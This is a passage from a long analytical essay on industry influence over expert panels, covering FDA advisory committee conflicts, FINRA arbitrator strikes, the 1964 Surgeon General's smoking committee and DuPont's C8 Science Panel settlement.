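Excluding the conflicted members would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but it would not have changed any outcome. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because removing any member from a unanimous vote for a drug shrinks the margin, and up to half of the votes in this analysis were unanimously in favour.

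A few votes can still decide a close case. In 2005 a committee outside the sample considered whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. Newspapers noticed this case because the result was striking, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

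Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger record of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug tended to vote in its favour. Members who also had ties to other companies did not, according to a passage quoted in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. RAPS was reporting on a newer paper that disputed whether conflicts affect committees' decisions at all.

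An adviser with several clients can risk disappointing one of them, as can an arbitrator who gets work from both unions and employers. This would explain Pham-Kanter's result, but so would selection, since a researcher who has spent years on one company's drug may have done so because they believe it works. Voting records alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, counting the members who have any tie to industry is a crude way to judge a panel, because it treats an adviser to six competing companies the same as an adviser to one.

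Committee members can have industry ties that don't appear in their own finances. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined how often the committees' patient and consumer representatives were active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. They write that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties than to those of its scientists. If studies of voting count these representatives as free of conflicts, they may understate how much industry money affects votes.

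The records also bear on the claim that nearly every expert has ties to the industry. In Lurie's sample, members and consultants declared conflicts at 51% of their appearances on the anaesthetics committee, but at only 10% on the reproductive health committee. The rate was 20% or lower on seven of the sixteen committees. Experts without ties are evidently harder to find in some fields than in others, so an agency should not accept an industry's claim that they are scarce without checking it.

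### Strikes in securities arbitration

The closest thing to a record of how an industry uses its strikes comes from disputes between American investors and their brokers. Brokers' contracts almost always require customers to take complaints to arbitration run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers. For each seat, FINRA draws a list of names at random, traditionally ten. The investor and the firm then choose by veto-rank with equal rights, each striking up to four names and ranking the rest.

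Egan and colleagues studied 4,699 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. They first compared what different arbitrators awarded in similar cases, allowing for the allegations, the place and the date. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation more industry-friendly awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had asked for, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike the other's favourites, and leaning towards the industry would not help anyone get chosen. In the 536 cases for which the researchers had complete lists, firms were better than customers at striking arbitrators who would rule against them. This advantage was bigger for firms with more experience of arbitration and smaller when the customer had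 a lawyer who specialised in it.

FINRA draws the lists at random, so neither side can influence which names it gets to choose from. This makes the result much more reliable than most comparisons drawn from real decisions. The result means that equal rights to strike names can still produce a panel that favors one side when only that side knows whom to strike. The effect of the specialist lawyers suggests that giving the less informed side money to research the names could remedy this.

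Egan and colleagues then built a model to estimate what customers lose. They calculate that the average award would rise by 8 percentage points of the amount claimed, or $60,000, if neither side had any say in choosing arbitrators. About 60% of the loss comes from firms being more skilful at striking arbitrators from the list. The rest comes from arbitrators, who earn nothing unless chosen, favouring firms more to avoid being struck. Hiring a good lawyer doesn't protect a customer from this second effect, because all the arbitrators on the list have become more favourable to firms.

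The $60,000 estimate is less certain than the 50% figure. Nobody can observe what arbitrators would award if they didn't care about getting chosen, so the estimate depends on a model. The model assumes that firms can see how each arbitrator leans and customers can't. That gap is real, but it varies from case to case, and the model exaggerates it. The model is still useful for showing how reforms that sound fair could hurt customers. It predicts that doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more reason to keep the job, and that letting both sides strike more candidates would also hurt uninformed customers.

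Earlier studies of labour arbitration found that arbitrators were much alike. Egan and colleagues attribute the difference from FINRA's arbitrators to information, since unions and employers both know the labour arbitrators. Another reason may be that FINRA's arbitrators are a more mixed group. Its roster of more than 7,000 people is open to anyone with two years of college and five years of paid work who completes a 12-hour course, and includes retirees and stay-at-home parents as well as people from the industry.

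Firms would still have an advantage in striking candidates for a scientific panel that meets only once, where reappointment matters little. The advantage might even be greater, because a company can pay someone to read everything the candidates have published.

### Comparing the experiments with the records

The FDA studies and the overall comparison in Gujarat can't show whether different people were chosen or the same people changed their answers. The experiments better isolate the effects of allegiance and incentives, and the lists from securities arbitration the effect of selection.

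| Evidence | Could different people explain the result? | Could the same people changing their answers explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues, all auditors | Yes | Yes |
| Duflo and colleagues, firms working under both arrangements | No | Yes |
| Murrie and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Puig and Strezhnev | No | Yes |
| Lurie and colleagues and Pham-Kanter | Yes | Yes |
| Egan and colleagues, choices from the lists | Yes | No |

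Most of the results show that findings tend to move towards a party that chooses or pays the expert, or that knows the candidates better than its opponent does. In the experiments, this happened even with qualified people whom nobody had picked for their opinions. So an agency can't remove the problem just by making sure that everyone on the list is competent and honest.

The effects differ greatly in size. Changing the arrangements in Gujarat cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. On the FDA committees in Lurie's sample, members with industry ties were only about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for a drug.

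Differences between the settings probably explain part of this. The factories hired the auditors, whereas the FDA picks its own committee members and excludes those with the largest investments. An auditor could also invent a number in private and expect nobody to check it, while a committee member votes in a public meeting, in front of colleagues who have heard the same evidence. Members would find it harder to ignore a dangerous side effect that a cardiologist at the same table has just described.

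But the FDA studies could also miss an effect of industry ties, because they compare members of the same committee. If members with ties persuaded their colleagues, everyone would vote alike and the difference would disappear. Lurie and colleagues checked for this by comparing whole committees and found no sign of it, though with only 76 meetings they could have missed a modest effect.

A one-time panel that publishes its reasoning would expose its members to criticism much as the FDA's committees do. If an industry can strike names, the panel would be selected much as securities arbitrators are. These similarities suggest less distortion than in Gujarat, and a bias that comes mostly from excluding certain experts. This is a guess, because none of these studies compares a one-time scientific panel chosen after industry strikes with the same kind of panel chosen without them.

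The records of government panels are unlikely to show whether an industry's strikes change what panels find, because no agency convenes enough panels on comparable questions. In the earlier example of fifteen experts, the industry's strikes cut the chance of a majority finding harm from 55% to 18%. An experiment would need about 25 panels with strikes and 25 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large at the usual 5% significance level. With three members per panel, that is 150 experts. If strikes cut the chance only from 55% to 45%, the experiment would need about 390 panels of each kind, or 2,340 experts.

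In a cheaper experiment, researchers could ask a few hundred toxicologists for individual verdicts on the same file, about a chemical whose effects later became clear. They could then give company lawyers the toxicologists' names and publications and ask whom they would strike. Comparing the verdicts of toxicologists who were struck and those who weren't would show how well the lawyers predict verdicts, and the researchers could then calculate how strikes would affect a panel of any size. To measure allegiance as well, they could tell a random half of the toxicologists, before they read the file, that the manufacturer had approved them. The experiment would not measure any effect of panel members meeting and arguing.

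## The Surgeon General's committee on smoking, 1962 to 1964

In 1962 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, let the tobacco industry strike names from a list of scientists who might judge whether smoking is harmful. The ten who served found unanimously that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men.

Leroy Burney, Luther Terry's predecessor as Surgeon General, announced in 1957 that the Public Health Service accepted heavy smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and in 1959 he called smoking the main factor in the disease's rise. Neither statement attracted much attention. In 1961 four health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President Kennedy for a national commission on tobacco, and he turned them down. In May 1962 a reporter asked Kennedy at a press conference whether he agreed with the findings against cigarettes. Kennedy joked that the stock market was in enough trouble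 already and promised an answer later. Two weeks later, with Kennedy's approval, Terry announced that he would appoint an expert committee, whose members he would choose after consulting health groups, federal agencies and the tobacco industry.

### How Terry's staff chose the ten

Terry (1983) described the selection two decades later in *The Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health*. On 27 July 1962 he and his staff met representatives of medical associations and health charities, the Tobacco Institute (the industry's lobbying arm), the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce, and the White House science office. He gave them a list of 150 biomedical scientists, none of whom had taken a major public position on smoking and health. Anyone at the meeting could delete names without giving reasons. Terry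 then invited ten scientists from different fields.

*Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) gives a slightly different account. Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber sat on the committee, and Donald Shopland joined its staff at eighteen. In their account, the organisations brought their own nominees to the meeting, making a combined list of 155. Terry told them they could eliminate a name "for whatever reason". Five names were removed, leaving 150.

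It is not clear that the industry struck anyone from the list. LeMaistre and colleagues write that the five failed to meet the agreed criteria, but they don't say who removed them. They also report that Peter Hamill, the Public Health Service doctor who ran the selection, said the tobacco representatives did not ask for anyone's removal. Hamill was well placed to know, but this is only his account. Terry doesn't say how many names came off the list, which in his version had 150 names before any deletions.

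Other accounts leave out the strikes. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, Terry invited the organisations to "nominate" members. Shopland told the Cancer History Project (2024) that the organisations put the list together. Most likely, they both suggested names and struck them. In November 1962 Terry wrote to a congressman that the Tobacco Institute had suggested several people, and that he had appointed only people whom the health organisations, the government departments and the industry all agreed were qualified. He wrote this within weeks of the appointments, so it is better evidence than his memory in 1983. The American Cancer Society could therefore strike names just as the industry could, which made the arrangement close to joint appointment.

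Hamill cut the 150 names to 118, then to 69, and recommended ten to Terry, who sent them to Kennedy for approval. Hamill looked for open-mindedness, intelligence and willingness to work. He also wanted at least one man the industry had proposed, and he chose two. Terry remembered that the first ten people selected all agreed to serve, but LeMaistre and colleagues name four who declined. Terry may have been counting only formal invitations.

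Even if the industry vetoed nobody, its power to approve members affected who was chosen, because Hamill set out to include someone it had suggested. An agency that wants an industry's consent may choose people the industry will like without waiting for it to object to anyone.

The rule against people who had taken a public position probably mattered more than the strikes. David Rutstein of Harvard Medical School complained to the White House that almost everyone who had worked on the problem had taken a stand, and that the government was running "a popularity contest". The rule also excluded committed sceptics, but in a 1960 poll about six in ten American doctors said that smoking definitely or probably caused lung cancer, so the rule presumably excluded more researchers who believed in the link than who denied it. It also weakened the industry's veto by hiding the candidates' views, as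 the strike model predicts.

The industry's part in the selection made some people distrust the committee before it had met. A couple in Minnesota asked Terry how a committee chosen partly from the industry's nominees could be unbiased. A woman in Kentucky told the Service that she expected a sham.

### The committee's work

The committee lost its first staff director before it held a meeting. In August 1962 Terry gave the job to Herman Kraybill of the National Cancer Institute. Kraybill then told a reporter from his home town that the evidence "definitely suggests that tobacco is a health hazard". On 6 September Hill and Knowlton, the Tobacco Institute's public relations firm, reported the interview to the institute's members in a confidential memo. Kraybill had to step down, and nobody replaced him until the following year, when Hamill, who had been doing Kraybill's job as well as his own,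 fell ill.

LeMaistre and colleagues don't say who wanted Kraybill out, and the memo shows only that the industry was watching. Kraybill's comment to the reporter agreed with what his employer, the Public Health Service, had been saying since 1957, and was milder. The committee still lost him as an administrator because Terry insisted on people with no public position.

Many members used tobacco. A November 1963 *Newsweek* article, reproduced in part in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and Health*, describes LeMaistre puffing on a pipe, the chemist Louis Fieser lighting a cigarette and the pathologist Jacob Furth smoking a cigar as they worked. LeMaistre and colleagues write that five members smoked cigarettes, but elsewhere they name six who didn't. Shopland told the Cancer History Project that the smokers, like smokers everywhere, didn't want to believe the evidence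 at first. Fieser kept smoking until he lost a lung to cancer, and then campaigned against cigarettes.

The committee reviewed some 7,000 articles with the help of more than 150 consultants and did no experiments of its own. Nobody could ethically make people smoke for decades, so the main evidence came from two kinds of study. In one, researchers asked people with lung cancer and comparable people without it how much they had smoked. In the other, they recorded the smoking habits of large groups of people and tracked who died and from what causes. The industry usually replied that such studies showed only a statistical association.

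To answer that objection, the committee set out how it would decide whether an association was causal. The CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) lists its five criteria:

- Consistency: whether different studies find the same association.
- Strength: how much more common the disease is among smokers.
- Specificity: how closely the exposure is tied to that particular disease.
- Temporal relationship: whether the smoking came before the disease.
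- Coherence: whether a causal link fits the other known facts about the disease.

The members also decided that every conclusion had to be unanimous, with no minority report. This gave each of them, including the two the industry proposed, a veto over the text. The rule led to long arguments and some cautious wording. The cancer chapter was the hardest. Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, gave so much weight to inherited causes that the chapter was in disarray in late summer 1963. Leonard Schuman, an epidemiologist, took 30 days off from his university to rework it.

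The industry also had a chance to supply evidence. It had helped pay for a reference book of nearly 1,000 pages that summarised more than 6,000 articles, and the Service hoped this would save the committee from reviewing the older research. The Service asked 11 reviewers to assess the book, and they found it thorough but biased in tobacco's favour, so the committee used it only as a bibliography. The Service also asked seven tobacco companies for their own research. Liggett and Myers submitted nine volumes, in which the members found little new, and Brown and Williamson sent only a letter.

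In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer, wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug, nicotine. Six months later the committee called smoking a habit rather than an addiction. The company's research might not have changed this, because Maurice Seevers, the member who dealt with the question, followed the World Health Organization's definition of addiction at the time. But the research was relevant, and the committee never saw it. On this point the industry gained more from controlling its own research than from having a say in who sat on the committee.

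### Pressure to finish early

Terry had promised the members at each of their first three meetings that nobody would impose a deadline. In March 1963 they tentatively agreed to finish by the end of the year. On 4 May, according to LeMaistre and colleagues, Assistant Surgeon General James Hundley told them that this was now too late. They could either let the Service's staff write the report and then approve it, or stop their inquiry at once and sign a report based on what they had. The members had not yet written the cancer chapter or settled their criteria for causation. Hundley would not explain the hurry or say whether Terry knew about it.

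The members sent Hundley out of the room and talked for about an hour and a half. They questioned him again, got no further and sent him out a second time. Stanhope Bayne-Jones, a former dean of Yale's medical school, then told him that the Service could not put the members' names on a report they had not written. Hundley gave in when Bayne-Jones said that if the Service insisted, all ten would resign that day and hold a press conference that afternoon.

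Hundley dictated the official minutes, and neither his two options nor the threat appears in them. The story therefore rests on what participants remembered, mostly decades later. In a 1966 interview, Bayne-Jones gave a milder account, in which Hundley offered to have the staff write the report and the committee answered with a kind of declaration of independence. He doesn't mention a threat to resign in the passages that LeMaistre and colleagues quote.

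It is even less certain who was behind the ultimatum. Hamill said Hundley had told him the pressure came from the White House, and Hamill suspected that the tobacco companies or the Democratic Party had asked for it. No document confirms this. Several of the politicians who wrote to Terry demanding a quicker report were critics of the industry who thought the government was stalling. Hamill may even have caused the crisis himself. He had been asking members about extending the study by 18 months, which would have pushed the report into the middle of the next presidential campaign, and Hundley may have heard about this.

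The episode is thus good evidence of government pressure but weak evidence of industry pressure. Still, a hasty report would have suited the industry no matter who asked for it, because the members would have been giving opinions they could not yet support.

The members risked little by making the threat. They had university posts to go back to, and the Service paid them only $50 a day plus travel and subsistence. The Service would also have struggled to replace ten people whom both the American Cancer Society and the Tobacco Institute had accepted, so the industry's approval may have helped to protect the committee.

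After May, the members controlled the text until publication. The Government Printing Office printed the report in secret, and Terry did not see it until it was in final print.

### What the committee found

Terry released the report on 11 January 1964, a Saturday, when the stock market was closed. The committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and far outweighs every other factor. The evidence on women was less extensive but pointed the same way. An average smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop lung cancer, and a heavy smoker at least twenty times as likely. Smokers' overall death rate was 70% higher than non-smokers'. The committee also called smoking the most important cause of chronic bronchitis and found associations with emphysema, heart disease and low birth weight.

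Cigarette consumption fell by 15% in the next three months, though over the whole of 1964 it fell by only 5%.

### Did the industry's approval make the report credible?

The best comparison is with the Royal College of Physicians of London, which reported early in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contributes to heart disease. The tobacco industry had no say over who wrote that report, so a panel could reach the right answer, and persuade some people, without the industry's approval. Terry cited the British report as one of his reasons for setting up a committee. Michael Pertschuk, an aide to Senator Maurine Neuberger, read about it in the *Washington Post* and wrote a speech for her, and she became the Senate's leading critic of smoking.

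But the British report did little to convince the American public. In a 1962 Gallup survey, only 38% of respondents believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, four years after Terry's committee reported. In a 1966 survey of California Medical Association members, 91% agreed that cigarettes were a serious health hazard.

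Crediting this difference to the industry's approval would be a mistake, because Terry's committee was American and official, published far more of its evidence, and reported after two more years of research. By 1968 cigarette packets had also carried a health warning for two years. The CDC attributes the report's standing to its open, systematic method and to the choice of members whom people would consider unbiased. The rule against members who had taken public positions could have given the committee that reputation even if the industry had never seen the list.

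Approving the committee's members evidently did not bind an organisation to accept their findings, though that approval should have mattered most to the industry and its allies. The American Medical Association had helped select the members, with the same right as the industry to strike names, but it did not officially endorse the report and refused to join the council that health organisations set up to act on it. It was also accepting millions of dollars from the tobacco industry for research.

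The industry responded more quietly in January 1964 than it had to the Royal College's report, whose validity the companies had used Hill and Knowlton to attack publicly. The only notable dissent from an industry spokesman came from Clarence Cook Little, the scientific director of the industry's research committee. He said that scientists did not yet know enough about any suspected cause of lung cancer. He did not accuse the panel's members of bias, which would have been awkward because he had attended the meetings at which the industry helped to compile and screen the list of candidates.

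The industry did not challenge the report at once, which is the best evidence that approving the committee's members limited its reply, but there are other explanations. Eighteen days after the report came out, George Weissman of Philip Morris wrote in an internal memo that the public's reaction had been less severe than he had feared. A company that thinks a story is fading has good reason not to revive it. LeMaistre and colleagues give six reasons for the lack of an immediate challenge, and all six concern the quality of the work, not the industry's part in choosing the members. They helped write the report, so they might be expected to credit the work, but they also describe the industry's inclusion as a shrewd way of disarming opposition.

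The companies were quiet for only weeks before they went back to arguing that the evidence was merely statistical and that more research was needed. Terry complained in 1983 that they were still saying so. They could make that argument without criticising the committee's members. Letting an industry approve a panel's members may still help protect the panel against charges of unfairness. In 2011, two tobacco companies sued over the membership of an FDA committee, which they had no power to veto.

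The industry's approval probably added some credibility to the report, but less than the quality of the evidence and the members' lack of a stake in the result did. It would have added much less if the committee had cleared cigarettes, because the people who wrote to Terry in 1962 would have pointed, with good reason, to the industry's nominees.

### The board the industry chose for itself

The industry already had its own scientific advisers. In December 1953, after experiments in which tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours in mice, the heads of the major tobacco companies met and agreed on a common strategy with help from Hill and Knowlton. As part of this strategy, they created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which began work in 1954 with Little as its scientific director. Its Scientific Advisory Board had nine scientists, who kept their posts at universities and other institutions.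 The industry chose them and paid for the research they oversaw.

The board mainly awarded research grants, whereas Terry's committee had to say whether smoking causes disease. The board could fund studies for years without answering that question, and each new study helped the companies argue that the answer was still unknown. The CDC says the industry's strategy was to deny harm, discredit the evidence and pay for research that would draw attention away from cigarettes.

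The industry's own board could serve the industry's interests even if all nine of its scientists were honest. A grant to study how viruses or heredity contribute to cancer may produce good research, but the industry decided the board's purpose, and that did not include reaching a verdict on smoking. The Surgeon General's committee did have to reach one. The industry helped choose its members in 1962 but had no control over its funding or the text of its report.

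### From the report to the labelling law

Terry's committee was advisory, so he could have rejected its report. At the press conference he declined to call it the official view of the Public Health Service. The Service adopted the report 16 days later.

The committee did not say what the government should do. In July 1962, with the industry's representatives present, the organisations had agreed that the committee would judge the hazard and a second phase would recommend what to do about it. The members therefore wrote only that smoking was a serious enough hazard to "warrant appropriate remedial action". The second phase never took place. By 1964 Lyndon Johnson was president, and he needed the votes of congressmen from tobacco states for his civil rights bill and other programmes.

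Without waiting for a second phase, the Federal Trade Commission announced a week after the report came out that it would make rules for cigarette labels and advertising, and by the summer it had a rule requiring health warnings in both. But six tobacco companies had already formed a secret committee of lawyers, who met almost daily for the next year to draft bills, write testimony and supply questions to friendly congressmen. In his memo, Weissman had recommended that the industry seek a mild federal labelling law to prevent stricter state laws.

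Congress passed such a law in 1965. From 1966 every packet had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". Senator Neuberger had asked for a warning that habitual smoking "is injurious to health". The law also barred the commission from requiring any warning in advertisements until mid-1969.

The industry risked little by helping to choose the committee. The committee's finding damaged the industry's reputation, but Congress would decide how to regulate the business in response, and the industry had far more influence there. Congress did not ban cigarette advertising on radio and television until the end of the decade.

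## The panel DuPont agreed to be bound by, 2005 to 2012

The tobacco companies helped choose the Surgeon General's committee and were then free to dispute its findings. Forty years later, the chemical company DuPont gave up that freedom in a settlement with people whose drinking water it had polluted. The two sides agreed to choose three scientists together, and DuPont promised not to contest in court that its chemical could cause any disease the scientists linked to it.

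DuPont began using perfluorooctanoic acid, also called PFOA or C8, in the 1950s to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and released it into the air, landfills and the Ohio River. According to *In re E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (Stranch, 2022), a federal appeals court's opinion in a later case, the company knew by the 1960s that C8 was toxic to animals and by the late 1980s privately considered it a possible human carcinogen. DuPont nevertheless released more of it between 1984 and 2000. Documents from a 1998 lawsuit revealed the pollution, and local residents sued in 2001. The next year a West Virginia judge let them sue together as a class of nearly 80,000 people.

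### The team that set a safe level in 2002

DuPont had already helped set up one panel on C8, the C8 Assessment of Toxicity Team, under a November 2001 agreement with West Virginia's environmental and health agencies. The team was to decide how much of the chemical people could safely drink. A DuPont toxicologist sat on it alongside government scientists and outside consultants. The residents suing DuPont had no say in who joined. In 2002 the team settled on 150 parts per billion (ppb), compared with 1 ppb in DuPont's own 1991 guideline for drinking water.

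The team's membership may not explain its answer. The team had to rely mostly on animal experiments, and regulators' estimates of a safe level have fallen far since then, as evidence about people has accumulated. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a limit of 0.004 ppb. But DuPont had even less evidence in 1991, when it chose a figure 150 times stricter than the team's.

### The terms of the settlement

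The two sides settled in November 2004, and the court approved the agreement in February 2005. A 2015 court order reproduced on case.law quotes many of the agreement's terms. The two sides had to agree on three epidemiologists (scientists who study patterns of disease in populations) who were independent of both. The lawyers interviewed candidates and chose three university researchers, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland. Each side could reject any candidate, so neither could tilt the panel simply by rejecting those it feared.

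DuPont had to pay for the research, but the Garden City Group, a separate firm that reported to the court, administered the money. The panel needed only two votes out of three to adopt a study plan or a finding, so a single member could not block a result, whereas any member of the Surgeon General's committee could.

Most of the evidence came from the residents. The class voted to pay members their share of the settlement only if they had a medical examination. Brookmar, an independent company, surveyed about 69,000 people and took their blood between August 2005 and July 2006, according to *The C8 Science Panel*, a web page by Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, one of the law firms for the class. That is more than five in six members of the class. DuPont therefore couldn't withhold the main evidence from the panel the way Brown and Williamson had withheld its nicotine research from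 the Surgeon General's committee.

For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" with C8. Its answer bound both sides:

- If it found a link, DuPont could not dispute "general causation" when a class member sued over that disease. DuPont also had to pay for medical monitoring.
- If it found no link, class members could never sue DuPont over that disease, even if later research showed that C8 causes it.

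Under the settlement, general causation meant that C8 was probably capable of causing a disease. Specific causation meant that it had probably caused the disease in a particular person. DuPont kept the right to dispute specific causation, so a class member with kidney cancer would still have to convince a jury that C8 had caused the cancer. Nobody in the class could sue over an illness until the panel had finished.

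DuPont therefore stood to gain from its promise. The Regulatory Review's *Can Personal Injury Plaintiffs Regulate Dangerous Chemicals?* (2021) notes that the company agreed to fund the panel on condition that a finding of no link would end its liability.

### What counted as a probable link

The phrase "probable link" came from a 1999 case in which West Virginia's highest court ruled that people could make a polluter pay for medical tests before they fell ill. Among other things, they had to show a probable link between the chemical and human disease. The court didn't say how strong the evidence had to be, but the settlement defined a probable link as one that is "more likely than not" among class members, given the available scientific evidence.

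The panel still had doubts about the standard five years into its work. In January 2010 Fletcher emailed both sides to ask how to interpret it. Bilott (2010), a letter from one of the residents' lawyers, arrived four days later. Robert Bilott told the three that they were not doing ordinary academic research but standing in for a judge and jury. If the evidence leaned towards a link even slightly, by 50.1% to 49.9%, they had to find one. He contrasted this with the 90% or 95% confidence that scientists usually want. (The comparison is loose, because the 95% in a statistical test is not the probability that a link is real.)

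Bilott was right about the threshold, which the settlement spelled out. But he was also an advocate pressing the panel to read the standard in the way that best suited his clients. Joint appointment didn't stop such pressure, but it gave the panel reason to put its question to both sides. DuPont later used Bilott's letter against the class in court. The members also had little to gain by pleasing anyone, because the panel would disband once it had reported.

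### What the panel found

The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012) shows how the members worked. They pooled data on 28,541 residents and 3,713 people who had worked at the plant. They used records of the plant's releases, the wind, the flow of the river and groundwater, and people's addresses and jobs to estimate how much C8 each person had in their blood over the years. They counted only cases of disease that medical records confirmed, which left 348 of the 2,872 people who reported rheumatoid arthritis.

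The panel's study had 161 confirmed cases of ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. The quarter of people with the most exposure had more than three times the risk of the quarter with the least, and the risk rose steadily in between. Among the 30 cases that began after the survey, the pattern was similar but could have been due to chance. Nobody else had studied C8 and autoimmune disease in people, and there were no animal data on the question, so the panel based its finding of a probable link on its own study alone.

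By contrast, the panel found no probable link for multiple sclerosis. The estimated risk in the third exposure quarter was about 1.6 times that in the lowest, but the risk in the second quarter was below that in the lowest, and the overall trend could easily have been due to chance.

Between December 2011 and October 2012 it linked C8 to six conditions:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- thyroid disease
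- ulcerative colitis
- high cholesterol
- pregnancy-induced hypertension, including pre-eclampsia

The 2015 court order counts more than 40 diseases for which the panel found no probable link, and Stranch about 50.

The panel acknowledged that, with so many diseases under study, some would appear linked to C8 by chance. A finding of no probable link also did not rule one out, since a disease with a 40% chance of being linked got the same finding as one with a 1% chance. If the 50 or so diseases with that finding each had a 10% chance on average (an invented figure), C8 would be linked to about five diseases that no class member can sue over.

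The findings did not end the public argument. When the last reports came out, Harry Deitzler, another lawyer for the class, said they left "no doubt" that C8 had caused serious disease, according to the West Virginia Record's *Science Panel releases final C8 exposure reports*. His claim was much stronger than the panel's findings, which were based on a standard of "more likely than not." Deitzler also said DuPont was blaming the diseases on family history and lifestyle. The company was still free to doubt the links, though it had promised not to dispute them in class members' lawsuits.

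The findings also led to the medical monitoring program, for which DuPont must provide up to $235 million if necessary. The program pays for tests but not treatment, according to Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler's *C8 Class Action Settlement Details*. The two sides jointly chose three doctors to design the tests. Baker, one of the three, describes general screening every three years, open to class members regardless of their exposure, in *C8 (PFOA) Medical Monitoring Program as Component of a Class Action Settlement* (2021).

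### How the findings have held up

In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence on PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes C8. It found sufficient evidence of an association with kidney cancer and with abnormal blood fats such as high cholesterol, and limited or suggestive evidence for the panel's other four conditions. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of animal experiments and evidence of how C8 acts in the body. The agency considered the evidence from studies of people limited. That evidence concerned kidney and testicular cancer, the two cancers the panel had linked to C8.

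None of the six links looks like a mistake, although the evidence for several would not satisfy a scientific body that wanted something close to proof. This is to be expected from a panel that had to decide whether each link was more than 50% likely. The two later reviews' agreement with the panel is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both relied partly on the panel's own studies.

The findings of no link look less secure. The panel found no probable link with low birth weight or breast cancer, but the National Academies committee later found sufficient evidence that PFAS reduce growth before birth and in infancy, and limited evidence of a link with breast cancer. The two bodies asked somewhat different questions, because the committee considered several chemicals together and reduced growth does not always lead to low birth weight. Still, a class member who believes that later research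 supports her cannot reopen the matter.

### DuPont tries to narrow its promise

About 3,500 class members sued DuPont over diseases the panel had linked to C8, and the federal courts gathered their cases before one judge in Ohio, Edmund Sargus. DuPont accepted that the panel's findings bound it, but in 2014 it argued that each plaintiff still had to prove how much C8 they had taken in and that this dose was enough to cause their disease. The company said the panel had found higher risks only in the most exposed groups, so the findings might not apply to everybody.

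The argument had some scientific basis. If exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by R, then (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people are in excess of what would have occurred without it. The panel's figures for ulcerative colitis give these shares:

| Exposure to C8 | Risk relative to lowest quarter | Share of cases in excess |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.00 | none, by definition |
| Second quarter | 1.89 | 47% |
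| Third quarter | 2.58 | 61% |
| Highest quarter | 3.18 | 69% |

A plaintiff has to show that C8 more likely than not caused the illness. On these figures alone, someone in the less exposed half of the population would fall short. The shares may be too low, though, because the lowest quarter drank C8 too and because C8 may have brought forward some cases that would have happened anyway. The relative risk of kidney cancer barely exceeded 1.5 even at higher exposures, according to the *Brief of Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2016), which two other industry groups joined in support of DuPont. At a relative risk of 1.5, a third of cases are excess, so hardly anyone with kidney cancer could have won on statistics alone.

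Sargus rejected DuPont's argument twice, in December 2014 and in 2015. The class consisted of people who had drunk water with at least 0.05 ppb of C8 for at least a year, and the panel's task was to find links among "Class Members". A link therefore applied to all of them. He also pointed out that DuPont was protected from claims over more than 40 diseases, and that no class member could overcome that protection by challenging the panel's reasoning.

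The second reason seems stronger. The word "among" could cover a link that exists only in the more heavily exposed part of a group. But if DuPont could set aside a finding of a link because one plaintiff's dose was unusually low, a person with an unusually high dose should be able to set aside a finding of no link. Each side had agreed to accept findings against it in exchange for the other side doing the same, and DuPont was asking to keep the findings in its favor while reopening those that favored the plaintiffs.

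DuPont then cited Bilott's letter, in which the class's own lawyer had told the panel that a probable link required less evidence than causation. DuPont argued that a probable link therefore couldn't establish causation. Sargus answered that DuPont had agreed to concede general causation whenever the panel found a probable link, and that the parties were free to make that bargain even if a link was scientifically the weaker claim. A binding finding can thus carry more weight in court than the scientists who made it would give it.

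The Chamber of Commerce had a better argument about specific causation. Even if a small dose of C8 can cause kidney cancer, it may be unlikely to have done so in a given person, and DuPont had explicitly kept the right to argue this. But the Chamber overstated its case when it said Sargus had practically told the jury to find against DuPont on causation. In a later trial, DuPont could mention the plaintiff's dose and present evidence of other causes, though it could not argue that the dose was too low to cause his cancer. The jury in that trial found for one plaintiff, Travis Abbott, and failed to agree about another, who had kidney cancer. Stranch takes this as a sign that the jurors knew specific causation was still open.

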